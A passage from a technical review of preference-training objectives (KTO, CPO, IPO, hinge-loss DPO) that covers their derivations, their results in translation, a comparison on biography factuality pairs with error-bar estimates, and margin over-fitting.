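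The same mechanism can keep KTO from learning true facts. If a biography correctly says that an actor trained as a surgeon, but training on other actors' biographies makes such a statement much less probable, KTO stops raising its probability. It can likewise stop lowering the probability of a false answer that training has made much more probable. An answer that is merely improbable under the starting model is not affected, because its log-ratio is still zero.

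Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of under-fitting and suggest a lower β and more passes through the data. An answer 50 nats below z gets 3% of the maximum push when β = 0.1 but 94% when β = 0.01. In their tests, the flat end of KTO's curve was a net benefit. When they replaced the curve with DPO's, which keeps pushing on hard answers, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 53.5% to 42.5%.

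They also analyse contradictory labels. Suppose 60% of comparisons favour answer A over answer B, and 40% favour B. With β = 0.1, DPO's loss is lowest when training raises A's log-probability relative to B's by log(0.6/0.4)/0.1, or about 4 nats. If the reference model favours B by more than that, B remains more probable after training. KTO with equal weights keeps raising A relative to B. That is better if the majority of labels are right, but if a fact-checker makes the same mistake 60% of the time, KTO keeps raising the false answer instead.

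### The paired version called "kto_pair"

Some comparisons that report a KTO result used a different loss. Hugging Face's TRL library once offered a setting called "kto_pair" in its DPO tool, which takes ordinary preference pairs. The reference point for the chosen answers was the average log-ratio of the rejected answers in the batch, and vice versa, with negative averages set to zero.

In the two-biography example, with no other pairs in the batch, the good biography's reference point is 0 and the bad one's is 3. The bad biography's loss is then 1 − σ(0.1 × 10), where 10 is DPO's margin. Half of the loss now depends on the pair, a dependence KTO was designed to avoid. The reference points also come from the matched, deliberately selected answers that Ethayarajh and colleagues excluded from their estimate.

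The kto_pair version of KTO has no separate weights for good and bad answers and cannot use unpaired answers. Hugging Face described it as highly simplified and recommended its separate KTO tool instead. A poor score for kto_pair is therefore weak evidence against KTO.

### KTO's original results

Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models of 1 to 30 billion parameters on general human preferences and had GPT-4 judge the answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness. After SFT, KTO performed about as well as DPO. Without SFT, it was significantly better on the 7- and 30-billion-parameter Llama models, partly because DPO's answers became very long and sometimes included whole invented conversations. KTO still outperformed DPO on Llama-7B after the researchers discarded 90% of the desirable answers and reweighted the rest. In a human evaluation with 214 comparisons for each method, raters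 preferred KTO's answer to the dataset's example answer 72.9% of the time, against 62.1% for DPO.

They also trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, on a general preference dataset and ran standard benchmarks. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, GSM8K has school mathematics problems, BBH has difficult reasoning tasks, and TydiQA has questions in several languages, each with the relevant passage.

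| Training | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 57.2 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 |
| DPO | 58.2 | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| KTO | 58.6 | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 58.0 | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 |

KTO's large gains were in mathematics and reasoning. On MMLU, the closest of these tests to factual recall, it led DPO by 0.4 points, and on TydiQA it was about 5 points behind. These results made KTO a credible alternative to DPO, but they provide little evidence about whether KTO makes a model more factual.

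### Deriving CPO from DPO

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed CPO for machine translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Its loss for one pair is

−log σ(β[log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x)]) − log π(y⁺ | x)

The first part of the CPO loss is the DPO loss without the reference terms. Those terms cancel if the reference model is uniform, giving every answer the same probability. The second part, the likelihood term, is SFT on the chosen answer.

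Xu and colleagues justify the uniform reference with an upper bound. They assume an ideal reference model, π_w, that gives each chosen answer a probability of 1. The proof has three steps, in which d stands for log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x) and c stands for log π_w(y⁻ | x), which cannot be above zero.

1. The chosen answer's reference term is log 1 = 0, so the DPO loss becomes log(1 + exp(−β(d + c))).
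2. Adding βc, which does not depend on the model in training, gives log(exp(βc) + exp(−βd)).
3. Since exp(βc) is at most 1, this is no larger than log(1 + exp(−βd)), which is the loss with a uniform reference.

Lowering the uniform-reference loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. However, a model that gives the chosen answer a probability of 1 must give the rejected one 0, which makes c infinite, so the argument is better read as a motivation than as a guarantee. It also concerns an ideal model rather than the starting model, so it gives no reason to expect CPO to keep the trained model close to the starting one.

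The likelihood term comes from a constraint that keeps the trained model close to π_w on the chosen answers. Xu and colleagues turn this constraint into a penalty with weight 1, and the penalty simplifies to −log π(y⁺ | x).

### What each part of the CPO loss does

The preference term widens the gap between the two answers, but both can become less probable in the process. The likelihood term prevents this by raising the chosen answer's probability.

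The balance between CPO's preference and likelihood terms depends on whether the software sums or averages the likelihood term over tokens, which the formula leaves open. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and a starting log-probability of −104 nats, and the rejected answer starts at −100. With β = 0.1, the preference term's gradient with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability has a magnitude of 0.06. If the software sums over tokens, the likelihood term's gradient has a magnitude of 1, which makes CPO almost the same as SFT. SFT software usually averages instead, which reduces that magnitude to 0.005 and makes the preference term 12 times as strong as the likelihood term.

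Dropping the reference model saves memory and time. According to Xu and colleagues, DPO uses twice as much memory as CPO and twice as much computation per token in the forward pass. Developers can get much of the same saving with DPO by computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, before training.

In exchange, CPO no longer measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. Its loss depends only on the current probabilities, so it is the same whether the model moved 1 nat or 100 to reach them. The coefficient β no longer limits drift and only sets how large the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers must be for the preference loss to become small. As with SLiC-HF, the training signal from a pair also depends on its initial gap. At β = 0.1, the gradient of the preference term with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.098 if the chosen answer starts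 40 nats behind, but 0.002 if it starts 40 nats ahead.

Ethayarajh and colleagues also tried KTO without a reference model. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53.5% to 47.5%, and the results became more sensitive to the weights.

Two other well-known methods work without a reference model. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) adds to the SFT loss a penalty based on the ratio between the odds of the chosen and rejected answers. SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization) compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and requires the chosen answer's average to be higher by a set amount.

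### The likelihood term and false claims

A chosen answer only has to be more accurate than the rejected one. Suppose two biographies each make 20 claims, and 14 are true in the chosen one and 10 in the rejected one. The likelihood term raises the probability of the whole chosen biography, including its six false claims.

DPO has this problem to a lesser degree. It also tends to make a false claim more probable if the claim appears only in the chosen answer. But if both biographies give the same wrong birth year in a similar sentence, the increase from the chosen answer and the decrease from the rejected one roughly cancel. The same happens in CPO's preference term, but its likelihood term still makes the wrong year more probable. The SFT stage before DPO in Tian and colleagues' recipe can also reinforce false claims, since it trains on all the sampled answers.

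### CPO in translation

Xu and colleagues started from ALMA-13B-LoRA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model. For about 2,000 sentences in each of ten language directions, they collected a human translation, one by GPT-4 and one by ALMA. Two automatic quality models, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored all three without using the human one as a reference. The highest-scoring translation became the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one the rejected answer. The table gives average KIWI-XXL scores on test sentences.

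| Model | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B-LoRA | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| + SFT on chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| + DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| + DPO with likelihood term | 84.74 | 82.42 |
| + CPO | 85.74 | 82.43 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 82.60 |

DPO made the model slightly worse, and adding the likelihood term to DPO produced most of CPO's advantage. CPO's gain therefore came mainly from combining a preference term with a likelihood term, not from removing the reference model. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate by Kocmi and colleagues (2024) that a difference of 1.24 points on this scale matches human judgement about 80% of the time. CPO's 3-point gain in translation from English is well above that threshold, but its 1-point lead over DPO with the likelihood term is not.

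Since the same quality models selected the pairs and graded the results, Xu and colleagues also asked four bilingual speakers to rate English translations of 400 Chinese sentences. The average rating rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6, so the improvement was not just an artefact of the models' scores. The quality models can still miss serious errors. *M²PO* (2025) describes a Chinese translation that left the English word "evacuated" in the middle of a sentence and still scored 80.08 on KIWI-XXL.

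CPO also changed the model's wording more than the other methods did. For translations from English, BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, fell from 31.87 to 27.03 after CPO, but only to 30.87 after DPO. Xu and colleagues consider BLEU outdated for strong models, and better translations can use different words. But the drop is also consistent with CPO's loss not limiting how far the model drifts from its starting point.

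The rejected translations had to be plausible. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with scrambled copies of the chosen ones, the score for translation from English fell from 85.74 to 83.13. *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) credits CPO, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback with renewing interest in preference training for translation.

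### CPO against hallucinated translations

In *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*, Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used CPO to reduce severe translation errors. They started from ALMA-7B-R, which had already been trained with CPO for general quality, and built new preference pairs automatically.

1. Translate between 2 and 10 million English news sentences into each of five languages.
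2. Flag translations whose meaning is far from the source, using an automatic similarity model. Native speakers confirmed severe errors in 97% of the flagged Chinese translations and 87% of the German ones.
3. Sample 40 new translations of each affected sentence and select the one closest in meaning to the source, using a different similarity model.
4. Keep the pair if the new translation passes the original check.

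This produced about 16,600 pairs. The main experiments used a modified CPO loss that gives more weight to pairs with a larger difference in hallucination score. With this loss, the hallucination rate on development sentences that had previously caused hallucinations was 0.77%, compared with 1.03% for standard CPO.

On about 470,000 test sentences per language, the hallucination rate fell from 0.127% to 0.005%. It also fell from 0.273% to 0.030% in French, Italian and Spanish, which were not in the new training pairs. General translation quality dropped by 1 point, but mixing in Xu and colleagues' pairs recovered most of that loss.

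Tang, Chatterjee and Garg then trained with each part of the loss separately. The table shows the number of hallucinated translations in the development set.

| Translation from English into | Starting model | Preference term only | Likelihood term only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 202 | 10 | 216 | 7 |
| German | 47 | 5 | 124 | 1 |
| Icelandic | 384 | 72 | 441 | 37 |
| Russian | 186 | 83,836 | 127 | 2 |
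| Chinese | 2,178 | 174 | 931 | 73 |

The preference term alone gave a high average hallucination rate of 3.556%, but almost all of that came from Russian. In the other four languages, it removed most hallucinations. The likelihood term alone increased hallucinations in three languages. Using both terms kept the benefit of the preference term and avoided the collapse in Russian, which the likelihood term is meant to prevent.

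These errors differ from those in a biography. Between 58% and 86% of the hallucinated translations, depending on the language, kept repeating the same words, so much of the training taught the model to stop looping. The source sentence also contains everything the model needs, whereas writing a biography depends on what it can recall. The reduction was 75% instead of 96% when a looser threshold for what counts as a hallucination included subtler errors.

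In one of the published training pairs, the chosen translation contains a small factual error. The English sentence is about a fashion blogger's top two styling tips. The rejected Icelandic translation correctly gives the number as two but then repeats itself. The chosen one gives it as three, so both parts of the CPO loss train the model towards the wrong number.

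## Five objectives trained on the same factuality pairs

The original results for KTO, CPO and the hinge loss come from different tasks, data and starting models, so they cannot show which objective is best for factuality. Yuan and colleagues trained all five objectives on the same biography pairs and gave the resulting models the same four tests. Their paper came out in June 2024 and appeared at the NAACL conference in April 2025. They ran the comparison as a preliminary step towards their main proposal, which was to remedy poor transfer by adding training pairs about single facts.

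### How the experiment worked

Yuan and colleagues used two of Meta's chat models, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat (2023) and LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct (2024). They took names from a YouGov list of popular people, had each model write several biographies of each person, and scored every biography with FActScore. They built pairs from the scores in the same way as Tian and colleagues, getting 2,730 for LLaMA-2 and 2,777 for LLaMA-3.

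The 2,777 pairs probably cover few people. Tian and colleagues' recipe gives at most 45 pairs per person, and at that rate the set would need only a little over 60 people. Yuan and colleagues trained the chat models directly, without the SFT stage that Tian and colleagues used.

Each model was trained on pairs drawn from its own biographies. All five objectives used the same pairs for a given model, but LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 had different pairs, so differences between their results may partly reflect the data.

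Every run trained all of the model's parameters for three passes through the pairs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. The batch size was 4, with gradients accumulated over 4 steps on 4 GPUs. For LLaMA-3, that means about 130 updates if the batch size is per GPU, or about 520 if it is the total across all four. The list of training settings doesn't include values for β or τ.

Two of the objectives were simplified versions. The one labelled RSO was hinge-loss DPO without RSO's sampling, and the one labelled KTO was TRL's paired setting, "kto_pair".

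### The four tests

The in-domain test consists of requests for biographies of 44 people. The first out-of-domain test, FAVA, has 100 open-ended requests, such as one to explain the company Hypermarcas, including its industry and a key person. FActScore is the metric for both tests.

The false-premise test, FPQA, comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Whispers that Shake Foundations* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2024). To build each question, they took a fact that a model stated correctly when asked directly, changed one detail and put the altered fact into a question template. An answer counts as correct if it contains the true detail, such as 1921 for a question that dates Einstein's Nobel Prize to 1922. A model therefore can't score well just by disputing every question, but an answer that rejects the premise without giving the true detail is also marked wrong, and long answers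 have more chances to include that detail.

The comparison lists 986 questions for FPQA, but the scores suggest that 948 were used. LLaMA-3's starting accuracy of 82.91% matches 786 correct answers out of 948, while out of 986 it would be 817.5. All twelve scores for the starting models and the biography-trained ones are within 0.01 points of a whole number of correct answers out of 948. *Whispers that Shake Foundations* describes a set of prize questions of the same size for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, with 237 facts in four wordings each. If this was the test, LLaMA-2 could state every fact in it when asked directly, and its starting accuracy of 22.99% reflects a tendency to accept the premise rather than a lack of knowledge.

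The short-answer test, KUQA, takes its questions from *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for making models forget selected knowledge. *RWKU* covers 200 famous people and subjects related to them, and includes only questions that LLaMA-3 8B had answered correctly. The researchers chose the people from a YouGov list, so some questions may be about people whose biographies were in the training pairs, and differ from the training task only in form.

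Jin and colleagues grade answers by ROUGE-L recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer in the same order. If the reference is "New York City", "She was born in New York" scores two-thirds. The results table labels the KUQA scores accuracy, but they are probably ROUGE-L recall too, because 74.29% of 946 questions is 702.8, which is not a whole number. Extra words never lower recall, so a model that starts giving shorter answers can score lower even if it knows just as much.

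### The scores

The table shows the results of training on the biography pairs alone. All figures are percentages except the counts of correct and wrong facts, which are averages per biography.

| Model and training | Biographies | Facts: correct / wrong | Open-ended (FAVA) | False-premise (FPQA) | Short-answer (KUQA) | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LLaMA-2-7B-Chat** | 82.11 | 27.41 / 6.02 | 60.37 | 22.99 | 68.09 | 58.39 |
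| DPO | 87.35 | 29.23 / 4.30 | 62.37 | 36.18 | 65.11 | 62.75 |
| Hinge-loss DPO | 87.63 | 28.30 / 4.02 | 62.18 | 35.76 | 65.08 | 62.66 |
| IPO | 85.66 | 29.05 / 5.05 | 64.30 | 37.03 | 64.67 | 62.92 |
| KTO (paired version) | 82.88 | 28.14 / 5.75 | 61.25 | 43.99 | 60.92 | 62.26 |
| CPO | 89.15 | 28.48 / 3.52 | 62.31 | 34.49 | 67.44 | 63.35 |
| **LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct** | 86.37 | 33.86 / 5.43 | 69.14 | 82.91 | 74.29 | 78.18 |
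| DPO | 91.94 | 35.77 / 3.20 | 72.32 | 56.01 | 70.21 | 72.62 |
| Hinge-loss DPO | 89.82 | 37.09 / 4.25 | 70.93 | 47.26 | 70.84 | 69.71 |
| IPO | 82.81 | 33.50 / 7.09 | 68.11 | 85.76 | 56.15 | 73.21 |
| KTO (paired version) | 86.17 | 32.70 / 5.32 | 69.24 | 65.93 | 73.95 | 73.82 |
| CPO | 91.25 | 36.18 / 3.50 | 71.43 | 59.92 | 67.21 | 72.45 |

### Results on biographies

DPO, hinge-loss DPO and CPO raised the biography score of both models by 3.5 to 7 points without making the biographies less informative. Across the 44 LLaMA-3 biographies, DPO reduced wrong facts from 239 to 141 and increased correct ones from 1,490 to 1,574. On LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, it cut the share of wrong facts by 29%, close to the 33% that Tian and colleagues achieved with the same starting model.

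IPO raised LLaMA-2's biography score by 3.6 points but lowered LLaMA-3's by the same amount, and the number of wrong facts in LLaMA-3's biographies rose from 239 to 312. Because IPO made LLaMA-3 worse at the task it was trained on, that model's other scores are weak evidence of how well a factuality gain transfers. Its false-premise accuracy of 85.76%, though the highest in the table, is no evidence that IPO taught it to check facts.

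The paired version of KTO hardly changed either model's biographies, but it raised LLaMA-2's false-premise accuracy by 21 points and lowered LLaMA-3's by 17.

On LLaMA-2, DPO and its hinge-loss version scored within half a point of each other on all four tests. This may be because most margins stayed below the point where the hinge loss reaches zero. Yuan and colleagues do not report the margins, though, and on LLaMA-3 the two objectives differed by 8.75 points on false-premise questions.

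### Results on other kinds of question

On FAVA, nine of the ten runs improved the score, but by less than 4 points each. Some of these gains came from adding correct facts instead of removing errors. After CPO, LLaMA-2 averaged 19.61 correct facts per answer, up from 18.46, while the number of wrong ones stayed at about 12.

The false-premise results depend on the starting model. Every objective raised LLaMA-2's accuracy, by 11.5 to 21 points. On LLaMA-3, IPO raised accuracy by 2.9 points, while the other four objectives lowered it by 17 to 36. DPO narrowed the gap between the two models from 60 points to 20. LLaMA-3 already corrected most of the false premises before training, so its accuracy had more room to fall. The scores alone cannot show whether this explains why four objectives improved one model and worsened the other, because the two models also trained on different biographies.

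Short-answer scores fell in all ten runs. The falls ranged from 0.7 points (CPO) to 7.2 (KTO) on LLaMA-2, and from 0.3 (KTO) to 18.1 (IPO) on LLaMA-3.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that performance outside the training task either rises very little or falls. This fits most of the LLaMA-3 results, but LLaMA-2 made large gains on false-premise questions. They report a maximum drop of 8.47%, which matches the fall in LLaMA-3's four-test average after hinge-loss training, from 78.18 to 69.71. That average includes the biography score, which rose. The largest fall on any single test was in the same run, where the score on false-premise questions fell 35.65 points, from 82.91% to 47.26%.

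The four-test average also hides the pattern because it gives 44 biographies the same weight as 948 questions, and because most of its change comes from the false-premise test. DPO on LLaMA-3 gained 5.6 and 3.2 points on the two long-form tests but lost 26.9 and 4.1 on the other two, for an average loss of 5.6. The resulting model would be an improvement for a developer who wants a biography writer, but a developer who wants a general assistant would probably reject it.

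### How much could be chance

A test uses a sample of all the questions that researchers could have asked, so some of each change is chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the formulas for estimating how much. When each answer is right or wrong, the standard error of an accuracy s on n questions is

SE = √(s(1 − s)/n)

The standard error of LLaMA-3's false-premise accuracy is 1.2 points before training and 1.6 after DPO. If we treat the two results as independent, the standard error of the change is √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0 points, and the 95% range is about 4 points either way. Accuracy fell by 26.9 points after DPO, which is far outside that range.

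Both models answered the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise. If the two sets of answers had a correlation of 0.5, the range would shrink to about 3 points. Calculating the true figure would require the result for each question.

Related questions widen the range. If FPQA has four wordings of each fact and a model always gets all four right or all four wrong, the test effectively has only 237 questions, and the range doubles to about 8 points. Miller found that accounting for related questions multiplied the standard error by 1.1 to 3 on three real tests.

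FActScore gives each biography a percentage, so the formula for right-or-wrong answers does not suit it. For 44 biographies, the formula would give a range of about 13 points for DPO's change on LLaMA-3, which is much too wide. The error depends on how much scores vary between biographies, which the results do not include. If the standard deviation is 10 points, the range for a change is about 4 points. For the 100 FAVA answers, which cover more varied subjects, a standard deviation of 15 points gives about the same range.

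| Test | Estimated 95% range for a change | Changes outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (44) | about ±4 points, if the standard deviation is 10 | DPO and CPO on both models; hinge loss on LLaMA-2 |
| FAVA (100) | about ±4 points, if the standard deviation is 15 | none |
| FPQA (948) | ±3 to ±4 points, or up to ±8 with related questions | all except IPO on LLaMA-3 |
| KUQA (946) | about ±4 points | IPO and CPO on LLaMA-3; KTO on LLaMA-2; DPO on LLaMA-3 is on the borderline |

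The biography results depend on the assumed standard deviation. If it were 15, the range would be about 6 points, and only CPO's gain on LLaMA-2 would be outside it. Min and colleagues repeatedly scored random subsets of 40 biographies and usually got the same ranking of 13 sources. That is only partly reassuring, because those sources, which ranged from people to weak models, differed much more than these five objectives do.

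KUQA also has related questions, since several can concern the same person. If that doubled the range to 8 points, only IPO's 18-point fall on LLaMA-3 would be outside it. All ten runs lowered the score, which makes a real decline more likely, but this is weaker evidence than ten separate experiments would be because the runs shared their questions and, for each model, their training pairs.

The table of scores lists 40 changes from the starting models. Even if training had no effect, about two of them would fall outside their 95% ranges by chance. This hardly matters for changes of 15 or 20 points, but it makes changes near the edge of their range less trustworthy.

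Few differences between objectives are large enough to count:

- On biographies, DPO, CPO and the hinge loss are within about 2 points of each other on each model, so the test cannot rank them. IPO is 9 points behind DPO on LLaMA-3, which is well outside the range.
- On false-premise questions, IPO is 20 points or more ahead of every other objective on LLaMA-3. The hinge loss is 8.75 points behind DPO, which is outside the ordinary range but not one that makes the fullest allowance for related questions. CPO's lead of 3.9 points over DPO is inside both.
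- On the four-test average, the five objectives are within 1.1 points of each other on LLaMA-2. On LLaMA-3, the top four are within 1.4. The average has a range of roughly 2 points, so it separates only the hinge loss on LLaMA-3 from the rest. KTO comes last on one model and first on the other.

### Limits of the comparison

All these ranges cover only the choice of test questions. Training also involves chance, for example in the order of the pairs, and Yuan and colleagues report one result for each combination of model and objective. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. A model based on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct was trained with the paper's own version of DPO, using three random seeds, and its accuracy on a test of recall had a standard deviation of 1.75 points between seeds. If the same figure applied here, two runs that differed only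 in their seed would often end 2 or 3 points apart, and occasionally 5, which is as large as the biography differences between DPO, CPO and the hinge loss.

Using one learning rate for every objective may suit some losses better than others. Tang and colleagues' summarisation runs showed that the choice of β or τ matters at least as much, so IPO's poor result on LLaMA-3 might come from its settings. It might also come from the training code, if that code averaged the IPO loss over tokens as some versions of TRL do. Yuan and colleagues write the loss for whole answers, but it is unclear from their paper which version the code computed.

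The KTO rows have a more definite problem, since kto_pair is not the published KTO loss.

Some figures elsewhere in the results look like copying mistakes. LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 have the same biography score and fact counts (85.55%, 28.77 and 4.77) after IPO training on the biography pairs plus randomly selected questions. Two other LLaMA-3 runs, one with CPO and one with the hinge loss, have the same three FAVA figures even though they used different extra data. The rows for biography pairs alone contain no repeats like these, and their averages are correct.

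Both starting models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026. The false-premise results changed sign between two models released about nine months apart, so those results are a poor guide to how the same training would affect a current model.

### Later comparisons

No later study appears to have trained all five objectives on the same factuality pairs. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) covers DPO, KTO, ORPO and reinforcement learning, but not IPO, CPO or the hinge loss. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* concentrates on DPO and a modified version that uses true-or-false labels.

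The closest experiment to this comparison is by Yamamoto and Kawahara, who compare DPO, IPO and KTO. They first trained LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles so that it would store their content. They then wrote questions about the articles and built 52,582 pairs, with the reference answer as chosen and the model's own answer as rejected. At test time, the model answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions without seeing the articles.

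| Training (learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷) | Best accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.21% |
| DPO | 56.01% |
| IPO | 55.68% |
| KTO | 56.05% |

The three objectives scored within 0.4 points of each other, far less than the variation between seeds, and none improved on the starting model. IPO showed no sign of the collapse in short-answer recall that Yuan and colleagues found on LLaMA-3. However, the two experiments differ in many ways. About two-thirds of the rejected answers in the newer one were factually correct, so the pairs gave all three objectives a poor signal about factual accuracy.

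In Yamamoto and Kawahara's experiments, the learning rate made more difference than the loss. At 10⁻⁶, the rate Yuan and colleagues used, DPO's best accuracy was 52.77%, more than 3 points lower than at half that rate, and it fell to 47.01% by the end of training. Accuracy also fell sharply late in training at this rate with all the other losses tested, including IPO and KTO. Yuan and colleagues' biography-trained models may have stopped training before any similar decline, because their runs were much shorter, at only about 8,300 pairs each, counting repeats.

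## Over-fitting to small preference sets

In several of Yamamoto and Kawahara's runs, the model answered fewer questions correctly at the end of preference training than it had partway through. Most people would call that over-fitting, but in work on preference training the word covers three different problems:

- Accuracy on new questions falls as training continues.
- The margins on the training pairs grow without limit, because the loss keeps falling however large they get.
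- The chosen answers become less probable during training, along with the rejected ones. Researchers call this likelihood displacement.

Only falling accuracy is harmful in itself. A model can have huge margins, or give the chosen answers less probability than before, and still write more accurate answers to new prompts. Azar and colleagues designed IPO to keep the margins finite because they expected unlimited margins to make models worse. Experiments on language models only partly support that expectation.

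### Why DPO's margins have no limit

Azar and colleagues' argument has three steps.

1. Most preference sets contain each pair only once, so the chosen answer has won all of its recorded comparisons and the preference looks certain. It may be far from certain. If 80% of people prefer an answer and three of them compare the pair, there is a 51% chance that all three choose it. With a single comparison, the record always shows 100% for one answer or the other.
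2. In the Bradley-Terry model, an answer's chance of winning is σ(g), where g is its lead in reward. A 99% chance requires a lead of 4.6, and a 99.99% chance requires 9.2. Only an infinite lead gives 100%.
3. In the best model for the penalised objective, the margin is g/β. If g is infinite, so is the margin, whatever the value of β, and the rejected answer gets a probability of zero.

The coefficient β is meant to keep the model close to the reference model, but it has no effect at this optimum. The table shows the probability, calculated from the formulas, that the optimal model assigns to the less preferred answer. The prompt has only two possible answers, which are equally likely under the reference model.

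| Comparisons won by the preferred answer | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 10 | IPO, τ = 0.1 | IPO, τ = 1 | IPO, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.0001% | 20% | 46.5% | 4.7% | 42.6% | 49.3% |
| 99% | almost 0 | 1% | 38.7% | 0.7% | 38.0% | 48.8% |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 37.8% | 48.8% |

At β = 10, DPO's optimum gives the less preferred answer a probability of 38.7% if it loses 99% of its comparisons, but zero if it loses all of them. IPO's probabilities hardly change between these two cases. DPO's jump to zero matters most when two answers have been compared only once. If the better answer wins 80% of comparisons on average, a single comparison will favour the worse answer one time in five, and DPO's optimum then gives the better answer zero probability.

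Preference pairs built from factuality scores are unusually consistent. In Tian and colleagues' method, the biography with the higher score is preferred in every pair, so the 45 pairs from ten biographies never contradict one another. DPO's loss can therefore always be reduced further by widening the margin in every pair.

Azar and colleagues tested a small version of this case, with three possible answers ranked in a fixed order and each pair recorded once. After 18,000 training steps, DPO gave all the probability to the top answer at every regularisation coefficient they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference model when the coefficient was large. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

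The infinite lead arises even without the Bradley-Terry assumption that each answer has a single score. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, consider predictors that can treat every pair of answers separately. The predictor that minimises the logistic loss is still the log-odds of the preference, which is infinite when one answer always wins. A more flexible preference model would therefore not solve the problem if the loss stayed logistic.

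RLHF with a separate reward model has the same problem in theory. Azar and colleagues suggest that it avoids the problem in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which then under-fits the preference pairs and gives finite rewards, so the KL penalty works as intended. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

### How far real training gets

The argument describes the result DPO would reach if training never stopped and the model could adjust each pair independently. In real training, the run ends and adjusting one pair also affects others.

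A network's parameters affect many pairs at once, so pairs can conflict even if each one looks certain. Suppose the chosen answer gives more dates in 700 of 1,000 pairs and the rejected answer gives more in the other 300. If training could only change the model's general tendency to give dates, the best margin would be log(0.7/0.3)/β, or 8.5 nats at β = 0.1. But a network with billions of parameters can also learn the details of individual pairs. With fewer than 3,000 pairs, as in Yuan and colleagues' experiment, conflicts probably do more to slow the growth of the margins than to limit their final size.

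Training also stops long before the margins become infinite, and DPO's gradient shrinks as they grow. Suppose a single pair is trained by plain gradient descent with β = 0.1, and its margin grows at a rate proportional to the gradient of the loss with respect to that margin. If the margin takes 100 steps to reach 10 nats, it takes about 310 to reach 20, 5,600 to reach 50 and 810,000 to reach 100. The AdamW optimiser partly offsets the shrinking gradient, so margins can grow faster in practice. Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early can limit over-fitting, but treat it as a separate safeguard that DPO itself does not provide.

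*LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how far DPO's push on preference pairs fades during a run on general preference data. It tracked σ(βm)σ(−βm), which is 0.25 when the margin m is zero and shrinks towards zero as the margin grows. The average was 0.250 over the first 83 steps and 0.237 after that. A pair with a positive margin and a value of 0.237 has a βm of about 0.46, or a margin of 4.6 nats if β is 0.1. DPO's push on such a pair is still 77% of its starting strength. The average could hide a few pairs with much larger margins, but the typical pair was far from the infinite margin that minimises DPO's loss.

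Qu and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that DPO's push fades too soon. Their variant adjusts β throughout training to keep the push near a set level. The stronger push late in training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a general chat test, from 19.2% with DPO to 22.7%.

Yamamoto and Kawahara argue that the main danger is training past the best model for the penalised objective, not the shape of the loss. The best model must do at least as well on that objective as the reference model, whose KL divergence from itself is zero. The best model's KL divergence from the reference model therefore cannot exceed its gain in average reward divided by β. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the limit is 10 nats. They conclude that the best model stays close to the reference model.

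This does not contradict Azar and colleagues, because the limit assumes finite rewards. When a pair looks certain, DPO's implicit reward has no finite best value, so the loss does not stop training at the ideal model. Whether DPO trains past that model then depends on the learning rate and the number of steps.

### How IPO's target answers the argument

IPO's objective rewards an answer's average chance of winning, which cannot exceed 1. A 100% preference therefore adds only slightly more to the objective than a 99% preference, and the KL penalty always has a finite reward to balance. For a single pair, the best margin is 1/(2τ), or 5 nats at τ = 0.1.

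With ten ranked biographies, IPO cannot reach its target margin of 5 nats on all 45 pairs, because if the best is 5 nats above the second and the second is 5 above the third, the best is 10 above the third. The least-squares compromise keeps the biographies in order, and its margins grow with the difference in rank, from 1 nat between neighbours to 9 nats between the best and the worst. DPO's optimum makes all 45 margins infinite.

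IPO's target limits the effect of wrong labels but does not correct them. If the fact-checker ranks a pair the wrong way round, IPO raises the false answer to the same target as it would a true one.

Hinge-loss DPO also has a finite stopping point, while KTO's loss and CPO's preference term keep falling, as DPO's does. If unlimited margins were the main cause of lost accuracy, IPO and hinge-loss DPO should lose less accuracy than DPO, KTO and CPO during long training.

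### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

A chosen biography with a starting log-probability of −104 nats can gain at most 104 nats, because no probability can exceed 1. Any further growth in the margin must come from making the rejected biography less probable. In practice, the chosen biography often becomes less probable long before its probability reaches 1.

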